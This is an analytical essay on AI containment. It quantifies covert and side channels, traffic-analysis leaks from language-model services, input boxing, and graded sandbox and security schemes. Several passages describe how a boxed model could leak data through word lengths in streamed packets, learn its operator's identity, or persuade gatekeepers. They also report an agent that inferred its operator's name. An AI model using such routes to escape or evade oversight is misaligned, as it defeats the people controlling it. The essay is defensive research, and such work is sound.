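In *An information-theoretic model for adaptive side-channel attacks* (2007), Köpf and Basin analysed circuits that do arithmetic with a secret key. The simplest circuit multiplies a number by the key, working through the key one bit at a time. Each 1 in the key adds a clock cycle because it requires an addition, so the running time reveals how many 1s the key contains. For a 128-bit key, this count can be anything from 0 to 128, but it is usually about 64, so learning it removes only 4.5 bits of uncertainty on average. Timing the circuit again gives the same count, so the total leak stays at 4.5 bits however many multiplications the observer times.

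Suppose a confined program holds the key and can choose its running time from the same 129 possibilities. If it uses them all equally often and sends a different part of the key in each run, each run carries log₂ 129 = 7.01 bits, and 19 runs are enough for the whole key. The side channel has become a covert channel, although the observer's clock is no better than before. A program can do the same with its power use, memory access or anything else its computation affects. Measuring what a program leaks by accident therefore gives no upper bound on what a program could send deliberately by the same route.

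### Rates that experimenters have achieved

Researchers have built deliberate senders on many kinds of hardware. Gruss and colleagues passed data between programs through a processor's cache in *Flush+Flush* (2016), as did Maurice and colleagues in *Hello from the Other Side* (2017). Mordechai Guri and colleagues at Ben-Gurion University sent data from air-gapped computers, which have no network connection, using radio in *AirHopper* (2014), heat in *BitWhisper* (2015), fan noise in *Fansmitter* (2016) and light in *LED-it-GO* (2017).

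Studies of language-model services involve no deliberate sender. An observer records encrypted traffic and guesses what the user asked. Wei, Abdulrazzag and colleagues (2024), in *When Speculation Spills Secrets*, tested whether the observer could tell which of 50 known queries a user had sent. Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, tested whether the observer could tell which of six kinds of request it was. For both studies, the table gives the min-entropy leakage implied by the observer's accuracy. A rise in accuracy from 2 to 77.6 per cent, for example, is a factor of 38.8, or 5.3 bits.

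| Channel | Published figure | Distance | What the experimenters installed or observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor cache (*Flush+Flush*) | About 4 million bits per second | Same processor | Programs on both sides, sharing some memory |
| Processor cache (*Hello from the Other Side*) | About 360,000 bits per second | Same machine in Amazon's cloud | Programs in two virtual machines |
| Light from a disk-activity lamp (*LED-it-GO*) | Up to 4,000 bits per second | Line of sight | A program on the computer, and a camera or light sensor |
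| Radio from a display (*AirHopper*) | 104 to 480 bits per second | 1 to 7 metres | A program on the computer, and one on a phone with an FM receiver |
| Fan noise (*Fansmitter*) | Up to 0.25 bits per second | Up to 8 metres | A program on the computer, and a phone with a microphone |
| Heat (*BitWhisper*) | 1 to 8 bits per hour | Up to 40 centimetres | Programs on two neighbouring computers |
| Encrypted traffic (Wei and colleagues) | 5.3 bits per response | Over 1,500 miles from server to user | Nothing installed; packet sizes observed |
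| Encrypted traffic (Pouryousef and colleagues) | 2.0 bits per response | Researchers' own server | Nothing installed; packet sizes and times observed |

At these rates, a 128-bit key would leak through the cache in less than a thousandth of a second, through the fan in eight and a half minutes, and through heat in at least 16 hours. *AirHopper* showed that ordinary software could make ordinary components act somewhat like a radio, yet Babcock and colleagues later listed an AI that turns such components into a radio among the more extreme speculations about escape.

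All six deliberate channels need a program running on the source computer. Getting one there is a serious obstacle for an outside attacker, but a boxed AI already runs on that computer. The designer has more control over the receiver. Banning phones and moving other computers away would remove the receivers used in most of these experiments, although somebody could bring a better one.

Each rate in the table is a lower bound on its channel's capacity. Suppose a box is allowed to leak at most 1 bit per second, and the best known method of signalling with its fan achieves 0.25. The box might still exceed the limit, because a better microphone or a better code could raise the rate above 1. Only an upper bound on capacity can show that the box meets its limit. Demonstrated rates can rise quickly. The channel in *Flush+Flush* was 6.7 times as fast as any earlier published cache channel, and the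 one in *Hello from the Other Side* was about a thousand times as fast as earlier channels in the same cloud.

Most of the literature consists of demonstrations that a channel works. These are easier to produce than upper bounds because they need only one working sender and receiver, while a bound has to cover every possible sender and receiver. For sound and radio, Shannon's theory gives a limit based on bandwidth and signal-to-noise ratio, but the designer has to assume the best receiver anyone might use.

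### What n measurements can reveal

Köpf and Basin found a way to calculate an upper bound on the leakage from a program whose behaviour is fixed and known. To learn a secret key, k, an observer gives the program an input, m, and measures a result, f(k, m), such as the running time. For each input, the possible keys fall into groups that give the same result, so the observer learns which group contains the real key. An adaptive observer uses each result to choose the next input.

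Bultan (2021), in *Quantitative Information Flow and Side Channels*, illustrates this with a program that has four possible keys and three inputs. The program answers at once or pauses briefly, depending on the key and the input. If all four keys are equally likely, the observer starts with 2 bits of uncertainty about the key.

| Input | Keys with no pause | Keys with a pause | Average uncertainty left |
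|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2, 3, 4 | 1.19 bits |
| B | 1, 2 | 3, 4 | 1 bit |
| C | 1, 2, 3 | 4 | 1.19 bits |

The best first input is B. If there is no pause, the observer tries A next, which separates key 1 from key 2. If there is a pause, he tries C, which separates key 3 from key 4. Two measurements therefore identify any key. An observer who had to choose his inputs in advance would need all three, because any two leave one pair of keys he can't tell apart.

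Köpf and Basin define Φ(n) as the average uncertainty that remains after n measurements by the best possible adaptive strategy. In the example, Φ(0) = 2, Φ(1) = 1 and Φ(2) = 0. Because Φ assumes the best strategy, no observer can learn more than Φ(0) − Φ(n) bits on average from n measurements. The same method works with other measures of uncertainty, such as the average number of guesses needed to find the key. That number falls from 2.5 to 1.5 after the first measurement and to 1 after the second.

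A much cruder bound only counts the possible results. If each measurement has at most r, then n measurements have at most rⁿ possible sequences of results, so they can reveal at most n log₂ r bits. For ten timings of the multiplication circuit, this gives 70 bits, although Φ shows that an observer can learn only 4.5. But calculating Φ requires knowing f, and an AI that chooses its own running time also chooses f. The cruder bound still holds in that case, so it is safer for a box.

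Even for an honest program, Φ is hard to calculate. With two possible results per measurement and 256 inputs, an exhaustive search for the best three measurements takes a number of steps proportional to 256⁸, or about 2 × 10¹⁹. Köpf and Basin therefore also used a "greedy" method, which always picks the input that reveals most at the next step. This is much faster, but it may miss the best strategy, so its result is another lower bound on the leak.

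Both methods also have to list every possible key, which is infeasible for 128-bit keys. Köpf and Basin simulated circuits with keys of two to eight bits and extrapolated to larger ones. In the more complicated circuits, one timing revealed more than the number of 1s in the key, and a second could reveal the rest of the key. These results assume exact timings. With noise, an observer would need more measurements, but the attack wouldn't necessarily fail.

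### Inferring a topic from encrypted traffic

Language-model services usually stream their answers, sending each token or small group of tokens as soon as it is ready. Encryption hides the words, but an encrypted packet is as long as its contents plus a constant. Anyone on the network path, such as an internet provider, can record the size and arrival time of every packet. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) reports that Weiss and colleagues used token lengths to reconstruct 27 per cent of responses and to infer the topic of 53 per cent.

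In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested whether an observer could recognise a single sensitive topic, the legality of money laundering. They had a language model write 100 versions of a question on this topic, then put each version 100 times to 28 models from major providers, along with 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They trained classifiers on the packet sizes and times, and tested them on versions of the question held out from training.

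They scored the results by the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged conversations that are about the topic, and recall is the share of on-topic conversations that the observer flags. A perfect classifier scores 100 per cent, and guessing would score about 50 in this experiment. The best classifier scored above 97 per cent for 17 of the 28 models. According to the text, these 17 exceeded 98 per cent, but only 13 of the published scores are that high. Scores were 82 to 84 per cent for Google's models and 71 to 78 per cent for Amazon's.

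McDonald and Bar Or's most alarming claim is about mass surveillance of a network where only one conversation in about 10,000 concerns the topic. They projected that, for the same 17 models, an observer could find a fifth of these conversations with 100 per cent precision. The projection rests on a small test. The perfect scores seem to mean that there were no false alarms in about 2,340 unrelated conversations, because a single false alarm in that many would produce the precision of exactly 10.5 per cent that recurs among their results for higher recall. That is compatible with a true rate of one in 800, at which the observer would get around 13 false alarms for every 10,000 conversations and precision would be below 2 per cent. McDonald and Bar Or advise reading these projections cautiously. The unrelated questions were also very varied, so the experiment doesn't show whether the classifier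 could tell money laundering from, say, tax evasion.

If the projection is right, it also shows a weakness in counting bits. When one conversation in 10,000 is about money laundering, the uncertainty about any given conversation is 0.0015 bits, so the average leak can't be larger than that. Min-entropy leakage is smaller still, because the observer's best single guess is nearly always "not about money laundering". Yet when the observer flags a conversation, his confidence that it is about money laundering rises from one in 10,000 to near certainty. A gain function that rewards him for finding the people who have such conversations would reflect the danger to them.

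Pouryousef and colleagues tried a broader task, which was to tell from the traffic whether a prompt asked for a summary, computer code, mathematics, logic, a technical explanation or something harmful. They ran ten models on their own server and gave each one 60 prompts 100 times. Using only the responses, their classifier was right 67.4 per cent of the time on prompts it had not seen, compared with 16.7 per cent for guessing. (The abstract gives 76.7, apparently with the digits swapped.) They recorded the traffic before it had crossed the internet, and their ten prompts per category cover only a little of what people ask.

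They also estimated how much the traffic reveals about which of the ten models is running. One group of measurements, the number of bytes in each burst of packets, contained 3.02 of a possible 3.32 bits. By Fano's inequality, an observer with that much information can be right at most about 97 per cent of the time; their classifier was right 86.9 per cent of the time. The 97 per cent limit depends on an estimate from samples that assumes the separate measurements are independent once the model is known. A better estimate could change the limit, so a designer can't treat it as a firm upper bound.

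In *NetEcho*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) tried to recover whole conversations. They examined seven common ways of deploying a language model and found full defences in only one. On medical and legal conversations, their classifiers identified the topic with about 90 per cent accuracy, and a language model then used the topic and the traffic to guess the text. Zhang and colleagues report recovering about 70 per cent of the information in each conversation. They aimed to match at least half of the meaning, and knowing the topic may already provide much of that.

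### What padding, batching and delay achieved

A service can defend itself by padding its packets with extra bytes, sending tokens in batches, or changing when packets leave. McDonald and Bar Or tested several of these defences on GPT-4o mini, which they chose because it was vulnerable and hard to protect.

Wei and colleagues tested defences against a more specific leak. Many services use speculative decoding, in which a fast method guesses the next few tokens and the main model checks them all at once. The server sends correct guesses together in a larger packet, so packet sizes show which parts of the answer were easy to predict. The table gives their results for REST, which takes its guesses from a store of existing text and was the most vulnerable method they studied.

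| Defence | Observer's score before | After | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding (McDonald and Bar Or) | 97.5% | 92.9% | Some extra data |
| Batches of five tokens (McDonald and Bar Or) | 98.2% | 94.8% | Less frequent updates |
| Dummy packets (McDonald and Bar Or) | 98.1% | 93.3% | Two to three times the traffic |
| Random padding of up to 48 bytes (Wei and colleagues) | 100% | 27% | Five to eight times the payload |
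| Batches from 20 rounds of decoding (Wei and colleagues) | 100% | 52% | Longer waits between updates |
| Padding every packet to 1,024 bytes (Wei and colleagues) | 100% | 2%, the same as guessing | 230 times the payload |

The first three scores are areas under the precision-recall curve and the last three are percentages of correct guesses, so the two sets aren't directly comparable. In both, random padding leaves a usable signal, partly because an observer can average out the padding over many packets. Padding of up to 48 bytes typically shifts a single packet's size by about 14 bytes from the mean, but it shifts the average over 400 packets by less than one byte.

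Batching worked better on most of the other models that McDonald and Bar Or tested, and they thought batches of five or more tokens removed most of the risk. But Alibaba's models already sent more than four tokens at a time, and the classifier still scored 99 per cent. McDonald and Bar Or judged that random padding probably makes the attack impractical with current techniques. OpenAI, Mistral, xAI and Microsoft introduced defences before the paper appeared, while other providers declined or didn't reply.

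Padding every packet to the same length guarantees that no classifier can learn anything from packet lengths, but an observer can still count and time the packets. Without any information about sizes, Pouryousef and colleagues' classifier correctly identified, 54 to 59 per cent of the time, which of ten kinds of task several AI agents were working on together. Guessing would be right 10 per cent of the time.

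To close the timing channel as well, a service would have to send packets on a fixed schedule. McDonald and Bar Or considered this but didn't test it because it would slow down the answers. In a doctoral thesis, Doychev treats this kind of trade-off as a game between an adversary and a defender who gives up performance for protection.

*Mirage* (2026) applies a fixed delay to a related leak. A service can save work when a prompt begins in the same way as a recent one, which makes the answer start sooner. Another user can submit a guess and learn from the delay whether somebody has recently sent that text. Mirage holds back suspicious requests until a target time τ:

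observed delay = max(actual delay, τ)

It shifts the rest of the answer by the same amount, because delaying only the first token would let later ones pile up behind it and reveal the delay. The target is the 97th percentile of the time an answer takes to start when there is no saved work, so 3 per cent of those answers would still start late. If answers with saved work never start late, the min-capacity is log₂ 1.03, or 0.04 bits per guess. This limit covers any method of analysing the starting time. The delay doesn't help against Whisper Leak, because it leaves the gaps between tokens unchanged.

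### When the model is the sender

All these traffic studies measure what an observer learns about users when the model isn't deliberately signalling. They are relevant to boxing because they show that differences in packet size and timing can survive encryption and, in some experiments, transmission across the internet. A model could therefore use these differences as a channel to signal to someone watching the network, who wouldn't need an account with the service or a way to break the encryption. The studies don't show that any model has used this channel, and their accuracy figures don't measure how much information it could carry.

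As a rough estimate, suppose that each token travels in its own packet, and that at 50 places in an answer the model can choose between two equally natural words, one a letter longer than the other. The packet sizes can then carry 50 bits per answer, so three answers are enough for a 128-bit key. Checking the answers against a trusted copy would not reveal the message.

If the service merges packets so that each contains five of the 50 places, the observer sees only how many of the five words were the longer ones, a number from 0 to 5. Each packet then carries at most log₂ 6 = 2.58 bits, and the whole answer at most about 26. Random padding of 0 to 48 bytes is a stronger defence. It cuts the capacity to about 1 bit per answer, because the observer can be sure which word the model chose only when the padded size is the smallest or largest possible, which happens one time in 49. But a model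 that could choose between words that differ in length by ten letters could send ten times as much through the same padding.

Timing is harder for a language model to control, since the server determines when each packet leaves. A model could still affect it indirectly by writing text that is easier or harder for speculative decoding to predict. How well a model could do this on purpose is unknown.

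A designer can bound the leak by restricting what an observer can see. If a service stops streaming, waits for a fixed time and sends each answer as a single packet in one of four sizes, the observer learns at most 2 bits per answer. This bound holds whether the model is honest or trying to signal, but users have to wait the full time for even a one-word reply.

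## Limits on the information that enters the box

Padding and fixed schedules limit what an observer can learn about the AI, but a designer can also limit what the AI can learn about the outside world, including the observer. An AI that doesn't know who its operator is can't use the operator's name in flattery, and one that doesn't know which software confines it will find that software harder to attack.

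Supporters of this approach, called input boxing, hope for a limit that holds however intelligent the AI is. They assume that the AI draws every conclusion its data allow. Its knowledge of the world then depends on what it had at the start, including its training data, and on what reaches it later through questions, files and sensors. On this view, the box holds as long as

I_T < I_X

where I_T is the information available to the AI at time T, and I_X is the least information it would need to escape. The idea draws on a theorem about machines that control other machines.

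### What a bit is worth to a controller

Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, a physics letter published in 2000, asked how much a controller gains by measuring a system before acting on it. A thermostat keeps a room within a small part of the range of temperatures it might otherwise reach, so they measured control by how far it reduces the entropy of the system's state. A "blind" controller, to use the terms of *Proof Explained*, acts without measuring, like a heater on a timer. A "sighted" one measures first. The theorem is

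ΔH_sighted ≤ ΔH_blind + I(X;R)

Each ΔH is a reduction in entropy, X is the system's initial state, and R is the controller's reading of that state. Each bit of information the controller gathers can therefore reduce entropy by at most one bit more than the best control possible without a reading.

Their example is a system with two states, such as a lamp that is equally likely to be on or off. The controller can flip the switch or leave it alone. If it acts without looking at the lamp, the lamp is still equally likely to be on or off, so the entropy stays at 1 bit. If it looks first and flips the switch only when the lamp is on, the lamp always ends up off, and the controller has used one bit of information to remove one bit of entropy. With a faulty sensor that is wrong one time in four, the controller gathers 0.19 bits, the same amount as the listener in the room with the noisy fan. The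 lamp then ends up on one time in four, which leaves 0.81 bits of entropy, so the controller has again removed as much entropy as it gathered information.

Some actions need no information. If the lamp has an "off" button, a blind controller can press it and remove the whole bit. Summaries of the theorem sometimes omit the blind term. *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021), for instance, gives the mutual information alone as the limit, which is correct for the switch but not the button.

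The proof treats a sighted controller as a blind one that starts with less uncertainty on average. After the reading, the average uncertainty is H(X|R), and the controller's action can remove at most ΔH_blind of it. The final entropy is therefore at least H(X|R) − ΔH_blind, and subtracting this from H(X) gives the theorem. The proof requires ΔH_blind to be the largest blind reduction from any starting probabilities, not just the actual ones. *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, a longer paper by Touchette and Lloyd, makes this explicit.

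The theorem best supports input boxing where the world keeps getting harder to predict. If every available action at least doubles the range of states a system might be in, a controller needs at least 1 bit per step just to stop the uncertainty from growing. An AI that received all its news a day late, as supporters of input boxing have suggested, would find it hard to manipulate a stock market.

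### From a lamp to the world

The step from lamps to escapes is harder to justify when a system has a lock. *One bit of observation can unlock many of optimization* discusses a system in which anyone with a short key can set any number of other bits. Suppose that a computer holds a million random bits of data, and that entering the right 20-bit code resets them all to zero. A blind controller with one try has about a one-in-a-million chance of guessing the code, so it removes only 0.95 bits of entropy on average. A controller that has read the code removes a million bits, so 20 bits of information improve the result by almost a million bits.

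The theorem still holds, but only because it defines the blind term as the largest blind reduction under any starting probabilities. Those include the case where the code is certain to be the one the controller enters, so the blind term is a million bits. The theorem therefore allows a reduction of up to 1,000,020 bits, which is useless as a limit on how much knowing the code helps.

The 2ᵏ bound on short messages describes the lock better. It allows 20 bits to multiply the average reduction by up to 2²⁰, from 0.95 to about a million. *Do-divergence* presents a related theorem that also holds for the lock. Under this theorem, the divergence between the outcomes of acting with and without looking is at most the information gathered. For the lock, the divergence is the logarithm of the factor by which looking makes the reset more likely, which is 20 bits. To sort n gas molecules into one of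 two containers, a controller needs at least n bits. These results limit how far information can improve the odds of an outcome, but not how much depends on that outcome.

Supporters of input boxing reply that a password is useful only with prior knowledge, or because it gives access to more information, which the designer can also restrict. The point about access applies to a library password, but not to a code that wipes a disk or opens a door. Prior knowledge matters, because a code is useless to somebody who doesn't know what it opens, but such knowledge can be compact. *One bit of observation* models the world as a string of bits that changes according to fixed rules. If the world has a million bits, listing a separate rule for each of the 1,000 bits that one key moves takes 80,000 bits. Writing the same knowledge as a single repeated rule takes about 90. The laws of nature are also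 very regular, so a little knowledge of them applies to many situations.

Entropy is also an incomplete measure of control. Touchette and Lloyd call the ability to limit it necessary for control but acknowledge that it isn't sufficient. If a door is certain to be locked, a blind controller can unlock it by flipping the lock, and the entropy is zero before and after. A fire that destroys a building increases entropy. The theorem limits neither the unlocking nor the fire. *When bits of optimization imply bits of modeling* credits the researcher John Wentworth with dividing the pursuit of a goal into reducing entropy and shifting the world towards the desired state, and the theorem covers only the first part.

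I_X is hard to use. It may be as small as one password, and the proposal gives no way to calculate it for a real box. It also isn't a sharp threshold, because an AI with 19 bits of a 20-bit code will still guess the code correctly half the time.

### A program that can't tell where it is running

To limit input, the designer must also know every route by which information can enter. A cheap camera installed to read instructions may pick up the vibrations of nearby voices, and a program with a clock can measure how busy its computer is. The essay *Side-channels* argues that a designer can close all such routes into a computation, but not the routes out.

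The essay's first condition is that the program must have no access to a clock, a network, randomness or anything else that could vary from run to run, and the computer's memory must correct its own errors. The second is that the developers must supply only data that would be just as likely in a universe with different physics, where octopus-like minds made of organosilicon had built the AI. The essay's best example is games of Go that a program plays against itself. Simulations of randomly shaped solid objects would be more useful to engineers but might carry more risk.

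Somebody outside a computer can time it, record its sounds or attach probes to it, but a program inside can only calculate. A correct calculation has the same result in a laboratory as on a ship, so the result carries no information about where the computer is. This is true of a program of any length if each step depends only on the supplied data and earlier steps. For any given set of data, the mutual information between the program's state and its surroundings is then zero, so the AI has nothing to analyse, however intelligent it is.

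Engineers already use deterministic programs for other reasons. Blockchain programs must be deterministic so that many computers can agree on the result. Chromium's *Deterministic execution*, a design note for a system that runs untrusted code, describes a text editor that could not receive new instructions from its creator.

The objections that readers raised in the discussion of *Side-channels* mostly concern the difference between an ideal computer and a real one:

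- **Arithmetic.** If eight processor cores each add up an eighth of a list, the rounding errors in the total can reveal the split. The essay's author replied that alien computers might well share many of our conventions, and expected at least 10 per cent of them to treat very small numbers as ours do. If so, noticing that convention gives the AI at most 3.3 bits. But there are many such conventions, and nobody knows how many bits an attack would need.
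- **Hidden clocks.** Rapid, repeated writes to one part of a memory chip can flip bits in a neighbouring part. The number of writes this takes may depend on their timing, so a program might use the flips as a crude clock. The reader who suggested this wasn't sure that it would work.
- **Memory errors.** The author cited a rate of 0.2 to 20 faults per billion device-hours. Training GPT-3, a language model from 2020, took roughly 1 to 3 million device-hours, so we would expect at most 0.06 faults in the whole run. That is reassuring about cosmic rays, but less so about faults that a program causes deliberately.
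- **Parallel processors.** Large models run on many processors at once, so they are prone to the rounding differences that complicated checks against a trusted copy. The author believed that a careful laboratory could remove this variation with no noticeable loss of speed, a claim that needs testing on a large model.

One reader called the argument circular, since a program that nothing outside can affect obviously can't learn about the outside. Engineers can still use the argument to work out what they have to achieve, but they then have to show that a real machine achieves it.

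The condition on data may be harder to accept than the one on hardware. An AI can master Go without learning anything about people, but it needs information about human biology to look for a cancer treatment, and it needs to know what existing factories can make before it can design a better processor. Even a set of abstract mathematics problems reveals something about the people who chose them.

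### What to withhold

Developers who want a more useful AI will have to give it some real data and decide what to leave out. Babcock and colleagues advise them to consider three kinds of sensitive information: personal details about the researchers, books on psychology, negotiation or salesmanship, and material on computer security, including manuals for the AI's own software and hardware. A more capable AI could also learn about people from novels, and about its surroundings from texts on engineering or physics.

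Security engineers usually distrust security through obscurity, meaning defences that depend on hiding how a system works. Babcock and colleagues think secrecy is more practical for a box, because the researchers control everything the AI learns from. They also warn that an AI able to run experiments might discover the hidden facts. Experts disagree about how much data this would take. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, has speculated that a superintelligent mind could learn much of how the world works from very little data. Dileep George, who co-founded the AI company Vicarious, has argued that acquiring knowledge takes a lot of gradual observation.

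Several of Babcock and colleagues' suggestions need no new theory. A filter can look for sensitive material in large datasets, although a researcher still has to decide what to share. Developers can let the AI act only in a virtual environment, such as an Atari game, that contains few clues about the real world. They can stop it from accumulating information about its researchers between runs and from reading the details of its tripwires, the monitors that shut it down if it behaves suspiciously. The most ambitious suggestion is to place all the AI's computations inside a virtual world and prove that even a full description of that world would reveal nothing significant about ours. Babcock and colleagues doubt that such a proof is feasible.

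Withholding information about people conflicts with another safety method, value learning, in which an AI learns what people want so that it can help them get it. The AI needs evidence of people's preferences, and the same evidence would help it manipulate them. An AI that reads about an operator breaking a rule to help a sick colleague could learn that people value kindness, but also how it might get that operator to break a rule. Babcock and colleagues hope that some subset of this evidence will be enough to teach values but not enough to manipulate people. They don't identify such a subset, and they expect that value learning will make withholding information less effective and that developers will therefore need other protections against manipulation.

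### What the model already knows

The strongest objection to input boxing is that it comes too late for a language model. Developers train these models on a large part of the public internet, which includes psychology textbooks, sales manuals, reports of software flaws and the documentation for most common operating systems. Limiting later input does not remove any of this information. The weights of a large model have room for trillions of bits, so even a strict limit on later input controls only a tiny addition to what they may already store.

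The formula for input boxing includes this knowledge in I_T from the start. Under Touchette and Lloyd's theorem, it is not newly gathered information, because a blind controller may use whatever it knew beforehand. For example, a model that has read lists of common default passwords can try one without learning anything about the target machine.

Developers could filter the training data instead, but they would need to remove implicit clues as well as obvious ones. A model trained without security textbooks could still learn a lot about security from ordinary program code, and removing that code too would make the model much less useful to programmers.

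A limit can still protect facts that the training data neither contain nor imply, mostly those about the particular box and the people who run it.

| Fact | Likely to be in the training data? | Can the operators change it? |
|---|---|---|
| How common operating systems work | Yes | No |
| What persuades people in general | Yes | No |
| Names and published work of the staff | Often | Only by changing the staff |
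| Private worries of the staff | Rarely | No |
| Settings and tripwires of this box | Only if somebody published them | Yes |
| Today's random encryption key | No | Yes, at any time |

The 2ᵏ bound shows why the last row is the safest. If the AI knows nothing about a random 128-bit key, it has a 1 in 2¹²⁸ chance of guessing it, and 20 bits of hints would raise that chance to at most 1 in 2¹⁰⁸. But if the night operator is one of 50 employees, the AI starts with at least a 1 in 50 chance of guessing who, and 6 bits are enough to identify that person with certainty. Personal details are worth withholding because they could help the AI persuade a gatekeeper, but counting bits gives little assurance that they will stay secret.

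Ordinary use can also reveal these facts. Operators' questions may show when they work and what worries them, and an error message may name the software that confines the AI. If developers have the AI repair the laboratory's code, it may need to read the settings of its own box. The resets that Armstrong recommends would make it harder for the AI to combine such clues across runs.

A box is therefore safer if it doesn't depend on hiding its design. Yampolskiy's protocol for safe questions, for example, is meant to rely on only one secret, an unpredictable shuffle. Operators can make a new shuffle for each run, so a leaked shuffle is useless in the next run.

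## Graded levels of containment

An unpredictable shuffle, a fixed reply time and a cap on uploads all make an AI slower or less convenient to use, and few developers would accept all three for a program that can only play chess. Babcock and colleagues therefore divide containment into light, medium and heavy tiers, according to how much effort researchers are likely to put into containing a given AI.

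### Light, medium and heavy

Light containment uses measures that are easy to install and cause little inconvenience, such as firewalls, virtual machines and software sandboxes, which restrict what a program can do on its computer. It suits groups whose AI is well below human ability and who mainly need to keep it contained until they notice they have made a breakthrough. Babcock and colleagues think light measures would probably not contain a superintelligent AI.

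Medium containment suits researchers who know that their AI may be close to human level. They can accept higher costs, as long as these stay within the same order of magnitude. They might add an independent system that supervises the AI in real time and test it with regular drills, or run the AI on specialised hardware. They could also emulate the processor in software, one instruction at a time, although this needs a lot of extra computing, according to the same guidelines.

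Heavy containment is for a superintelligent AI, and researchers need strong theoretical reasons to believe that the AI can't get round it. One example is to allow only a few yes/no questions and shuffle the answers securely. Another is homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer process data without decrypting it. A third is to put the data centre somewhere very hard to reach. Babcock and colleagues expect a developer who took such measures in a competitive field to fall behind.

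A heavy system includes the layers of a medium one, which includes those of a light one. The layers should work in different ways, so that a single flaw doesn't open them all, and the AI should have to break an inner layer before it can probe the next. Babcock and colleagues wanted several layers because they had searched a public database of software flaws and found that every major virtualization and sandboxing product they looked at had had a critical flaw within the previous two years.

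The tiers sort measures by the burden they impose and the confidence they provide, but greater confidence doesn't always require a greater burden. A counter that stops an AI after 1,000 answers adds little burden, and its limit holds however intelligent the AI is. The burden can also depend on the work the AI is doing. *Isolation Levels*, a guide to the software that the research organisation METR uses to test AI agents, gives timings for an optional setting that records each program an agent starts before letting it run. On a small machine, a task that ran programs one after another started 35 a second with this setting and 410 without it. With eight such tasks running at once, the figures were 190 and 360, and with 64 there was no difference. The twelvefold slowdown with one task is too much for medium containment, but with 64 tasks the setting would qualify as light.

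None of the three tiers has a threshold in bits. The bits in yes/no answers are easy to count, but Babcock and colleagues set no maximum and leave the information-theoretic limits of safe communication to later work. Putting the AI in a remote data centre gives no bits to count, because leakage depends on the centre's communications link, not its location. Homomorphic encryption hides the AI's work from the computer that runs it, but somebody has to decrypt an answer to use it, and that answer can carry as many bits as any other.

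### What other schemes grade

The Orange Book comes closest to grading systems by leakage. It requires covert-channel analysis from class B2 upwards. For B2, the developer must search thoroughly for covert storage channels, measure or estimate the maximum rate of each, and test whether the countermeasures work. Class B3 adds timing channels, and class A1 adds formal methods. For A1, the developer must look for channels by analysing mathematically how information can flow through a formal specification of the system. The National Computer Security Center recommended Millen's method for estimating the channels' rates, though it might accept another method based on information theory.

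A higher class therefore means that the developer knows more about the leaks, but not necessarily that they are smaller, because the suggested limits on bit rates were only advice. The Center thought that channels of 1,000 to 10,000 bits per second might be acceptable in a B2 system with only Secret and Top Secret material, because nothing could leak to anyone below the Secret level. The same rates might be unacceptable in an A1 system whose users had a wider range of clearances.

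RAND's 2024 report on model weights grades security by the attacker it can stop, from amateurs at Level 1 to the top-priority operations of the most capable states at Level 5. Anthropic's safety levels are based on what the model can do. In 2025, the company put Claude Opus 4 under its Level 3 protections because it couldn't rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make biological or other weapons. Both schemes mainly address outsiders who want to steal or misuse a model. A contained AI is already inside the laboratory, so a laboratory could be well protected against thieves and still contain its AI poorly.

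*The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in August 2025, describes a protocol for grading the sandboxes in which AISI tests agents. It has three separate scales: the tools the agent may use, its isolation from the host computer, and its access to networks. The separate scales can show that a sandbox is strong in one respect and weak in another. The model runs outside the sandbox, unlike in the box that Babcock and colleagues imagined. Only the commands it issues run inside, and an outside program passes them in. The text that the model writes is therefore a separate channel, and AISI was already considering attacks on the outside program.

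Restricting a network doesn't necessarily restrict what an agent can learn. In another experiment, AISI blocked all outside access except to the language models the agent needed, then told the agent to find out what it could about its surroundings. The agent identified the institute, worked out its operator's full name, and reconstructed a timeline of the institute's research. Some of the clues were in network settings and security certificates. A box like this, graded section by section, could score well for its network but still fail to hide the facts that Babcock and colleagues most wanted to withhold.

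METR has two levels of containment. At the "standard" level, an agent usually runs in an ordinary container, which separates it from other programs but shares the computer's kernel, the core of the operating system. At the "strict" level, the software removes most of the agent's privileges, keeps it off the shared kernel and blocks every connection that the people running the test haven't allowed. If the software can't apply one of these controls, it does not start.

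The strict level has an exception for GPUs, the processors that do most of the computation in modern AI. Babcock and colleagues warned in 2017 that GPU software is complicated and needs low-level access to the machine, which gives an attacker many possible targets. METR's hardened sandboxes can't use a GPU, so users who need one at the strict level have to allow an exception. That part of the test then runs in an ordinary container on the shared kernel, although the run as a whole still counts as strict.

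*Catching Treacherous Turn* (Turchin, 2021) describes four levels of defence that a developer would use together, modelled on those of a nuclear power plant. The first is a safe design. The second is monitoring that shuts the AI down if it starts to improve itself or turn against its owners, much as neutron detectors trigger the control rods in a reactor. The third is isolation, or boxing in the usual sense, which corresponds to the plant's concrete shell. The fourth is a set of ways to stop an AI that has already escaped.

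Turchin quantifies risk as the chance of disaster per use. He assumes a 1 in 10,000 chance that an AI makes a tragic error each time, which gives a 90 per cent chance of getting through 1,000 uses without one. Four levels that each failed one time in ten would give the 1 in 10,000 figure if their failures were independent, but an AI clever enough to defeat one level might well defeat the rest. If all four always failed together, the chance would be one in ten per use, and a disaster within 1,000 uses would be almost certain. Turchin expects many independent measures to have a fairly good chance of holding a human-level AI, but not a superintelligent one.

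*The AI escape is a red herring*, a TechRadar opinion article by the head of the software company Coder, describes a more recent taxonomy, from March 2026, that rates the strength of seven sandbox layers from 0 to 4. The layers include the file system, the network and the handling of passwords. A restriction that the agent can ignore scores 1, and one that the kernel enforces irreversibly scores 3. The scores are ranks, so a 4 is not twice as strong as a 2. They also shouldn't be averaged, because six layers with a score of 4 can't make up for a network with a score of 0.

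| Scheme | What it grades | Evidence for a grade | Numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Babcock and colleagues | Cost of measures and confidence in them | Theoretical argument, for heavy containment | None |
| Orange Book | Assurance about a computer system | Search for channels, with rates; formal methods at A1 | Bits per second, but no maximum for a class |
| RAND | The attacker a laboratory can stop | Judgement that the defences would probably succeed | No leakage rate defines a level |
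| Anthropic | What the model can do | Tests of dangerous capabilities | An upload limit, unpublished |
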